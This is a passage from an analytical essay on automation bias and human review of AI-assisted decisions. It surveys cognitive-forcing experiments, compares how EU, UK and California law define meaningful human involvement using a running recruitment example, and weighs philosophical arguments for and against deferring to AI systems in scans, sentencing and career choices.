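*To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known early experiment. Its analysis covered 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with its confidence. Others were given one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

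| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered 19 of the 41 points of accuracy that people lost by having the AI. People with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. The benefit was also narrower than the table suggests. When researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, but the difference was not significant.

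Forcing didn't significantly improve accuracy across all the meals. Since it helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy on the others, by about 5 percentage points on a rough calculation. Making people think again seems to have led them to reject some good advice along with the bad. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that chose a design by user ratings might therefore pick one that makes users' mistakes harder to see.

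*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests viewing cognitive forcing as a change in how much effort it takes to get the machine's answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still center on the machine's recommendation, because they explain only the recommended option. A doctor who has to wait 30 seconds for a draft reply may spend the time predicting what it will say, then see four reasons for telling the patient to stand up slowly and none for asking the patient to come in.

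In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had people compare their reasoning with an AI's. Participants estimated an applicant's chance of getting a graduate place and said how much each consideration, such as academic record or research ability, raised or lowered it. The AI did the same, and the two discussed where they differed. Either could then revise its view. The researchers chose difficult cases, on which people and the AI were each right only about half the time. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than with a conventional system that explained its recommendation.

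This design produces an unusually good record because it shows which consideration changed and whether the conclusion changed with it. It can't show that the person changed her mind for a good reason. People can also be persuaded to abandon a correct answer in a fluent conversation, as happened to students who argued with GPT-4.5. The experiment was exploratory and used cases that were hard for both sides, so it provides little evidence about routine work, where most drafts are probably fine.

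Later trials have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a finished draft, and planted errors in three of them. Before giving their final feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

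According to the abstract, questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group given those questions did accept the fewest faulty drafts, but the only significant difference was between it and the group that considered changed steps, which accepted the most. None of the forcing designs did significantly better than the condition without forcing.

A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, gave the assumptions group *lower* odds of accurate feedback than the control group. But the same analysis shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. This may be because the analysis coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round, in which case it would favour the assumptions questions. The paper doesn't settle whether those questions helped.

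Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, but the group that received them did worst at catching errors. The assumptions version may also have led more people to quit. The researchers assigned people to groups in turn, so the groups should have started at nearly the same size, yet 60 people completed the control version and only 45 completed the assumptions version. If the least patient people left, the remaining 45 would look more careful than typical users. Employees who can't leave might click through the questions instead.

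There is little evidence from professional settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people an employer would most want to reach. Raees and Papangelis found that design changes improved appropriate reliance in seven of the studies they reviewed, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

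Giving people something to check may work better than telling them to think. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

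No source the doctor can click on will tell her whether her patient has fallen, so she still has to think to ask. Xu and colleagues propose having several AI agents disagree in front of the user, with one playing devil's advocate. In the clinic, a second system could argue that the patient should come in. This would give the doctor an objection to consider, but she wouldn't have come up with it herself, and she might side with whichever agent wrote more persuasively.

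The clinic could find out what its doctor's own thinking adds by using a forcing design on one in twenty of her messages, chosen at random, and having her record her advice before the draft opens. At 2 extra minutes each, this would add about 9 minutes to a day of 92 messages. Suppose she changes 15% of the drafts on those messages and 3% of the others. The two sets should be alike because the selection is random, so for roughly 12 in every 100 ordinary messages, she is sending a draft she would have changed if she had thought about the patient first. She may make some of those extra changes only to stay consistent with the advice she recorded. A colleague who didn't know which replies came from which set could judge whether the changes improved them.

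## What the law counts as a human decision

The clinic can measure how much its doctor's judgment adds, but the law rarely requires such a test. Legislators and judges have written definitions that separate helping a person decide from deciding in their place. These definitions affect whether someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan can demand an explanation, a new review by a person, or neither.

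To compare them, suppose Marta is a recruitment officer at a large retailer. Each month a system scores job applications and recommends refusing 1,000 of them. She looks at each recommendation for about 20 seconds and confirms 950. She can open any file and invite any applicant to an interview, and she does so for the other 50. Did Marta refuse the 950 applicants, or did the system?

### Article 22 of the GDPR

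Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

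In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would have exempted any refusal that an employee confirmed by pressing a key. They said a review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make their own. He adds that some may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

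Marta clearly has the authority, because she used it 50 times. It is harder to argue that she considers all the relevant data, because she spends 20 seconds on an application that might include a CV, a letter and two references. A regulator who followed the guidelines could therefore treat many of her refusals as solely automated, even though she confirmed every one.

### When a score is itself a decision

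The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with a different way around Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

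The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a SCHUFA credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU identified three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU considered the concept broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

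The CJEU treated the score as the decision, so it did not have to assess how the bank's employees handled OQ's file. Whether or not a loan officer had read the file, SCHUFA's scoring involved no human judgment about her, and Article 22 applied to it if the score had a determining role.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, and the bank could not supply it because banks generally don't have it.

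A company therefore may not produce such scores unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because that law regulated the *use* of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German judges, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

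The ruling depends on a finding of fact, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks behaved and did not say how strongly a score must influence a decision or how to prove that influence. Banks refuse almost everyone with a low score, which suggests that they rely on it, but they might have refused many of the same people after reading their bank statements. The finding also covers only low scores. A bank could use the score as a filter, refusing everyone below a threshold and deliberating carefully about everyone above it. That would still be enough in OQ's case, because she was among the people filtered out.

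Marta's 95% looks a lot like "almost all cases". But in OQ's case, one company had the information and another issued the refusal. If the retailer built its own system, it has the information and also issues the refusals, so the argument about a gap in protection no longer applies. A court could still extend the ruling to Marta's employer on the ground that the scores largely determine who is refused. The case would be closer to OQ's if an outside vendor scored the applicants and kept its method secret.

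In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that would let organisations rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. National governments seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text left out the changes to Article 22. In mid-July 2026 the original wording still applied, because the GDPR proposals were still before the Council and the European Parliament (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

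### Preparatory systems and human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their purpose, so nobody applying it has to decide whether a particular refusal was human. It lists high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of four kinds of task:

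| Intended task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents by type |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Polishing the language of a report |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flagging a grade that doesn't fit a teacher's usual marking |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating documents for the person who will assess them |

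The third task comes with the condition that the system must not be meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. The human assessment comes first. The teacher has already graded the essay herself when the system flags it, though she may then change the grade. Similarly, the fellowship panellist consulted a language model only after posting the award letter.

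Preparation is harder to define. A vendor could call its shortlisting filter preparatory because it runs before the panel's assessment, even though it determines which candidates the panel considers. The AI Act prevents this for many such systems, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is preparatory. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their likely performance at work. Marta's system does that, so the exemption does not apply.

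If a system doesn't profile people, the exemption depends heavily on how its provider intended it to be used. The provider makes the initial assessment and must document it. But people may use the system differently. If teachers start waiting for the grading tool's warnings before they settle on a mark, the tool influences judgments it was only supposed to check.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

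The retailer could give Marta an override button and a course on automation bias, and she might still spend only 20 seconds on each applicant. Knowing about a bias also offers only modest protection. Green and Chen's participants gave risk more weight after seeing a score, apparently without noticing, and a general warning might not have helped them notice. The AI Act sets no minimum review time or expected override rate. A regulator could still argue that nobody can effectively oversee 1,000 refusals at that speed, but the argument would depend on the word "effectively" in the Act.

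The retailer also has longer to prepare than it once expected. In February 2026, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026) said the duties for listed high-risk uses would apply from 2 August 2026 unless the EU agreed on a delay. A separate Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

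### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations about what does and doesn't count.

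This wording addresses the token reviewer in the statute itself, whereas EU law leaves the point to guidelines. The UK Act is also more permissive, generally allowing an organisation to make significant decisions by automated means alone if it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. If a court found that Marta's involvement was not meaningful, the retailer could probably continue in the UK with added safeguards, but in the EU it would need one of the three exceptions.

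A court wouldn't necessarily find that. The system profiles the applicants, which counts against the retailer. But suppose Marta uses her 20 seconds to look for something the score leaves out, such as a note explaining a three-year gap in employment. She adds little to each decision, but her own judgment may be the reason for many of the 50 interviews.

### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including in hiring, housing and lending. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

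The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three-part legal definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who fails any part does not count, so a decision can be signed by a person and still have no human involvement in the legal sense.

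Marta would probably fail the second part if she opened files only for the 50 people she interviewed and judged the other 950 by their scores. She would pass if she analysed every file and then sided with the score each time. The definition concerns what a reviewer does and doesn't require her work to change any outcome.

An earlier draft of the rules (CPPA, 2024) would also have applied when a human reviewer used a score as "a primary factor" in a significant decision, including a conscientious reviewer who read everything but was strongly swayed by the score. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the CPPA says it narrowed the definition after public comments to focus on the riskier uses without human involvement, simplify compliance and move closer to the law elsewhere. It may revisit the definition later.

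The agency did keep one safeguard against evasion by exempting spreadsheets, calculators and similar tools only if they do not replace human decision-making. A retailer that used a spreadsheet to refuse everyone below a cut-off would still be covered.

If the rules apply, the business has to tell people about the technology beforehand and explain its logic and the outcome on request. People can also opt out, with exceptions that include certain hiring decisions and businesses that offer an appeal to a human. An applicant whom Marta rejected might therefore have a right to an explanation but not to opt out.

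### California's law on dismissals

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he called it overly broad and wanted to see first how well the privacy rules worked. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027. The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 bans some uses of automated systems, such as inferring an employee's protected status, whatever the decision, but its rules on human review and notice cover only the discipline and termination of employees.

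The review rules therefore don't cover Marta's refusals. But suppose the retailer also has a system that recommends dismissing warehouse workers, and she confirms 95% of those recommendations after an equally short look.

Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over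 the phrase.

The reviewer may use the same data that the system used, so corroboration is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a faulty scanner recorded a worker as idle for six hours. The system recommends dismissing her, and Marta checks the scanner's log, which contains the same error. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could correct faulty scores partly because they had heard calls that the tool didn't use. SB 947 allows Marta to consult comparable evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or a witness, but doesn't require it. An earlier version went further, since a California Legislature analysis describes a duty to conduct "an independent investigation".

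SB 947 requires more proof from employers. Once someone has shown that a system was used, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But the clause that shifts the burden refers to proof that a system made a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". "Deactivation" seems to be left over from the earlier version, and an employer might argue that the burden doesn't shift in a firing. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can also award damages.

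### What each definition would need as evidence

The same officer, working at the same speed, raises a different factual question under each definition:

| Definition | What it mainly turns on | Evidence about Marta |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority, competence, use of the relevant data | Her powers to reverse a refusal, her training, the files she opened |
| SCHUFA ruling | Influence of the score | What she would decide without it |
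| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Purpose of the system and its influence on outcomes | The provider's documents, and whether the system profiles people |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to oversee | The system's design and how she can intervene |
| UK Act | Meaningful involvement | What she adds to the profile |
| California privacy rules | Competence, analysis, authority | Her training, the files she opened, her power to change results |
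| SB 947 | Degree of reliance, then corroboration | What she checked for each dismissal |

Authority is the easiest to prove, because a job description and a record of successful overrides are usually enough. Competence is harder to prove. A certificate shows only that Marta attended a course, and her employer would have to test her on sample cases to find out whether she can tell a good score from a bad one.

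None of these laws specifies how long a review must take, so time matters only as evidence of other facts. Reviewing 1,000 refusals takes Marta about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, and would take 50 hours at three minutes each. If the retailer sets aside one working day a month for the task, its staffing plan shows that it never expected her to read the files.

But a short look is sometimes enough. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 applicants lacked a licence that the job legally requires. Marta can confirm that in seconds without weighing anything. All 50 of her interviews then came from the other 300 applicants, so she confirmed about 83% of the recommendations that called for judgment. The overall figure of 95% makes her look more passive than she was. A court would need to know whether the applicant in its case was refused for lacking the licence or for a reason that called for judgment.

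Influence is the hardest to establish, partly because the definitions cover different things. The SCHUFA ruling and SB 947's "primarily relies" concern how much the system's output contributes to the result, while the UK and California privacy definitions concern what the person contributes. Both contributions can be large. Marta might depend on the score to sort a thousand applicants and still notice the 50 whose scores were wrong. Her choice is nominal only if her own contribution makes no difference, and none of these laws expressly requires anyone to check whether a new fact about an applicant would have changed her answer. Her employer could check this by running the tests described in the previous section.

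An applicant has only a refusal letter, while the retailer has the scores, the logs and the staffing plan. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its basic principles, and SB 947 puts much of the burden on the employer in disputes about discipline. If no such rule applied, an applicant who suspects that nobody read his file would have to prove it without the retailer's records.

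## When letting a system decide may be justified

The laws in the last section treat human involvement as a protection for the people a decision affects. But if a system judged applications better than Marta does, some good applicants would miss out on an interview because she, not the system, reviewed them. The best-developed argument for letting the system decide comes from a theory about when people should obey governments.

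### Raz's argument for following an authority

In 1970 the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that a rational person must act on her own moral assessment every time, so she can never rightly do something just because an authority ordered it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential reply. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is that an authority has to serve the people who follow it. From the point of view of someone deciding whether to follow, the argument has four steps:

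1. Certain reasons apply to me whether or not anyone gives me instructions.
2. I am likely to do what those reasons support more reliably if I follow the authority than if I try to act on them directly.
3. In this matter, doing what the reasons support is more important than deciding for myself.
4. So the authority's directive takes the place of my own weighing of those reasons.

Raz calls step 2 the normal justification thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) illustrates it with taxes. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, but they can't easily work out what that share is or make everyone else pay theirs. A fair tax system helps them act on that reason. Raz adds that the authority's directives should rest on the reasons in step 1, not on aims of its own.

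Step 4 is the controversial one. On Raz's view, a directive is a weighty consideration that also gives a person a reason not to act on some of her other considerations. Its reach can be limited. For example, a manager's instruction might override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not her objection that the assigned task is dangerous.

Raz doesn't think that following an authority amounts to giving up one's judgment. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes him as writing that people who follow an authority keep their "ultimate self-reliance", because they use their own judgment to decide whom to follow. He compares following an authority to keeping promises, taking advice and using technical devices.

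Suppose, then, that a system offers an answer to three questions. Ruth chose to have her tumour monitored, and a radiologist must say whether the latest scan shows growth. Leo has pleaded guilty to theft, and a judge must sentence him. Amina has to choose between staying in research and training as a teacher. Raz's conditions apply very differently to the three:

| | Ruth's scan | Leo's sentence | Amina's career |
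|---|---|---|---|
| Would following the system serve the reasons better? | Later scans and biopsies can show | It depends on what the sentence is for | It depends partly on what she comes to care about |
| Is a good result more important than deciding for oneself? | Yes | Yes, as far as the judge's own interests go | Often not |
| Can the user find out whether the system is reliable? | Yes, with enough cases | Only for parts of the question, such as reoffending | Hardly, since she can't live both lives and compare |

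### Why adding a reviewer can lower accuracy

Even people who accept the argument for the scan may want a radiologist to check the system's answers. Whether the check helps depends on how good the system is.

Suppose the radiologist notices 60% of the system's mistakes but also rejects 6% of its correct answers. Since the scan either shows growth or doesn't, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, and the reverse:

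| In 1,000 scans | System right 80% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes she corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 48 | 57 |
| Final accuracy | 87.2% | 92.3% |

The same woman with the same skill improves the weaker system and makes the stronger one worse. A better system leaves her fewer mistakes to find and more correct answers to reject. If the system is right with probability *b*, and she catches a share *c* of its mistakes and rejects a share *f* of its correct answers, her review raises accuracy only if

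(1 − *b*) × *c* > *b* × *f*

With the 95% system, she would have to reject fewer than about 3.2% of its correct answers.

These figures are invented, but overrides by the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied showed that the problem is real. But people don't always make a good system worse. Players in the firefighting game did slightly better than the AI playing alone.

The case for removing the radiologist depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and which scans she reviews. If the 30 mistakes she corrects are growing tumours that the system missed, and the 57 she introduces are unnecessary follow-up scans, Ruth might well want her to carry on, even though accuracy falls. The hospital could also have her review only the scans that the system marks as uncertain. Suppose there are 100 of these among the 1,000, and they include 35 of the system's 50 mistakes. She would correct 21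 mistakes and make about 4 correct answers wrong, giving an accuracy of 96.7%. This optimistically assumes she is as good on difficult scans as on the rest, but it suggests that replacing her on 900 scans could be better than replacing her on all or none of them.

### Whether a system can be an authority

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some systems can be authorities on what to believe. If authority means being in a better position to know and being able to help others know, a system can have it without having beliefs or intending to communicate. He cites medical imaging as a field where AI is sometimes more accurate than doctors, though he acknowledges that such claims have critics.

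*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes, for government systems, between an authority on what to believe and an authority on what to do. The radiologist's system gives her a reason to believe that the tumour has grown, whereas a sentencing system would give the judge a reason to send Leo to prison for eight months.

Raz's conditions are much harder for the sentencing system to meet. Kirby reads Raz as requiring that an authority's commands come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. If an attempt requires intentions, perhaps no current system qualifies. Some would qualify on a looser reading, which requires only that the output depend reliably on the right reasons. But even that reading would exclude a risk score used to decide a sentence. The score predicts reoffending and takes no account of whether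 eight months is proportionate to the theft, so a judge who followed it would be considering only one of the reasons she has to weigh.

Stephen Darwall, a critic of Raz, makes another objection: a client may make more money by following her financial adviser than by deciding for herself, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she comply. Raz can reply that someone can be bound to follow a person who has no right to her obedience. Darwall's point matters more for Leo than for the radiologist, who needs only a good reason to use the system. Leo goes to prison whether or not the sentence helps him act on *his* reasons, so a court needs some further justification for imposing it on him.

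### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Lange accepts that some systems are authorities but rejects step 4, at least for beliefs. He considers what he calls the track-record argument: if a source is reliably better than I am, mixing its answer with my own evidence will make me less accurate, so I should replace my reasons with its answer. He objects that no source's answer reflects every consideration, and that users may wrongly assume a successful system's answer already reflects their own reasoning. A doctor who drops her medical reasoning for an unexplained verdict also loses the basis for noticing that something is wrong.

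He proposes that people should by default defer to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

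In an ordinary case where none of these exceptions applies, Lange's user does what Raz's would. They differ in how readily they look for exceptions. The last exception is very broad, because a judge can nearly always find something about a defendant that a system left out. If the radiologist used it as freely, she could easily reject more than 3.2% of the system's correct answers.

Raz recommends departing from a rule only in clear cases, so that people don't have to deliberate in every case about whether to deliberate. Quigley argues that even this gives authority too much weight, and that an automatic but defeasible habit of obeying the state is likely to produce better results than excluding one's own reasons. Such a habit seems right for the scan. The radiologist would normally accept the answer without much thought, but she would stop at once if the image showed a kidney and Ruth's tumour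 was in her lung.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Step 2 makes sense only if some answers are better than others. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) contrasts medicine, where clinical trials can measure a machine's accuracy over time, with pretrial detention, where there may be no ground truth. If a judge detains someone because an algorithm predicts a new arrest, nobody can find out what the detainee would have done if released.

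Even if everyone knew how likely Leo was to reoffend after each possible sentence, they might still disagree about whether the sentence should mainly protect the public, punish him in proportion to the theft or help him keep his job. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), describes a similar problem in lending. A bank may design a system to avoid bad loans even though it will turn away some people who would have repaid. The bank can then consider the system a success while a reliable borrower it rejected considers it wrong about her, without either being mistaken about the facts.

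A defender of automation can reply that the objection applies to judges too, because if there is no correct sentence for Leo, a human can't find it either. I think this reply works against anyone who uses the objection to argue that judges are more accurate. But the objection still removes accuracy as a reason for replacing judges, so the choice has to rest on something else.

Consistency may be one reason to let a system decide. If two judges give sentences of 6 and 18 months to offenders whose cases are alike in every relevant way, at least one sentence is wrong, assuming only one can be right. A system could remove the disparity by giving every such offender 18 months, even if that is the wrong sentence. Consistency is worth more when people have already agreed on a reasonable range of sentences.

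Like S's tube feeding, the scan requires somebody to make a value judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. But the hospital can debate that judgment openly and settle it before Ruth arrives, and the system's estimates can still be tested afterwards.

Amina's choice partly determines what would count as success. Kirby explains that, for Raz, autonomous people help define what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. If Amina becomes a teacher, her pupils' progress will matter to her in a way it doesn't now. A system might correctly predict that she would be more satisfied at fifty as a teacher, but she would still have to decide how much satisfaction matters to her compared with, say, finishing the research she has begun.

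### Being right without knowing why

Suppose a sentencing system gave the right answer, and the judge knew this. If the defendant asked why he got eight months, she could tell him only that the system is reliable. Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for accepting a moral verdict on someone else's word. Many find it more troubling than deference about facts, where, for example, we don't expect a patient to understand radiology before she believes her results.

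One explanation is that a judge who accepts a right answer without understanding it can't tell whether the same reasons apply to the next defendant, or notice when the reasons have changed. Susienka adds that judges who confront what a sentence does to a particular person keep asking whether the law itself is right. A judge who only relays correct applications of the current law would have less occasion to ask this.

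This seems to be a loss, but it is not obvious that Leo should suffer to prevent it. If the judge's sincere and well-understood reasoning would have led her to 14 months, he spends an extra six months in prison so that she can understand her verdict. A system that explained its reasons might also remove much of the difficulty, because she could assess them and reach the verdict herself. She would then be taking advice, which is not the concern here. But she would still need to tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one, which the students who argued with GPT-4.5 often couldn't do.

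Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that the danger is limited for another reason. Yang holds that moral perception depends partly on feelings such as fear, pity and shame. An artificial moral agent that lacked them could not bear responsibility, so people couldn't unload their moral judgment onto it and would have an incentive to keep deliberating. The last step is doubtful, because people can stop deliberating about decisions they are still responsible for. Marta remained responsible for her 1,000 refusals but spent only 20 seconds on each.

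Understanding matters most for Amina, who will have to keep doing the job and explain to friends why she left research. Knowing that the system recommended teaching wouldn't help her much after a bad lesson, even if the recommendation was correct. For Ruth's scan, understanding matters little except where it improves accuracy or helps the conversation about treatment.

### Someone who answers for the decision

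Susienka's main argument would apply even to a system that always agreed with human experts. It starts from the special duties that judges and doctors have towards particular people. She holds that everyone is entitled to what Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to a person simply as a moral agent. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a person who appreciates what is at stake for that individual, endorses the verdict as her own and communicates it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight", and she thinks AI can't do it because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. She concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should work out which.

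On this argument, Leo might object to an automatic sentence even if its length were exactly right, because he may want the person who takes away eight months of his life to look at him and know what she is doing. Improving the system wouldn't satisfy him, since his objection isn't about errors.

Susienka overstates part of her argument. She says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, and that people deserve a judgment about themselves and not a report about others like them. But a judge's experience also consists of other people's cases. If 90 of 100 patients with a certain kind of scan had growing tumours, Ruth has good reason to worry, although she might be one of the other ten. The more defensible complaint is that a system may consider only a few of the ways Leo resembles others and give him no chance to point out a difference.

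A right to a human decision also doesn't guarantee the attention that makes one valuable. A judge with 60 cases to hear before lunch may hardly notice Leo. Susienka herself doubts that giving a human the power to override a system would be enough. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a Council of Europe report, that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. To be worth having, the right would need to give the judge enough time to hear Leo and think about what he says.

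Another option is for the system to make the decision and a person to answer for it. This is quite attractive for the scan. A doctor can check the system's record, endorse its reading, talk with Ruth and take responsibility for the treatment plan without having read the image herself. Doctors already do much the same with laboratory results. Susienka could accept this, because her concern is with people who report an output without making it their own. The arrangement is less convincing for Leo's sentence. To endorse eight months as what he deserves, the judge would need some view about what he deserves, and forming that view is most of the work of sentencing.

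Susienka allows that people may sometimes reasonably prefer an AI judge, for example if the courts have a history of bias against them, and she does not think we should prevent them from having one. If she is right, respect for Leo could favour giving him a choice, but that wouldn't settle what to do if the victim of the theft preferred a human judge.

Amina isn't deciding about someone else, so nobody is failing to recognise her. But Susienka also thinks that people diminish themselves when they hand over responsibility for their own lives. Raz's step 3 leads to a similar conclusion through different reasoning. The Stanford entry gives the example of government psychologists who could pick better friends for a man called Alf than he would, and suggests that he should still choose his own. Amina likewise has reason to choose her own career, even if she would choose slightly worse. But if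 a system had information that one of the two training courses was about to close, the value of deciding for herself would not be a reason to ignore that information.

### Reasons that citizens can follow

A court sentences Leo in the name of the public, so its decision may have to satisfy people other than him. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that when a system can't give a justification people can understand, its decisions look arbitrary even if they are correct. Public bodies that weaken reason-giving, public participation and appeals therefore risk errors and also undermine the state's claim to govern through law.

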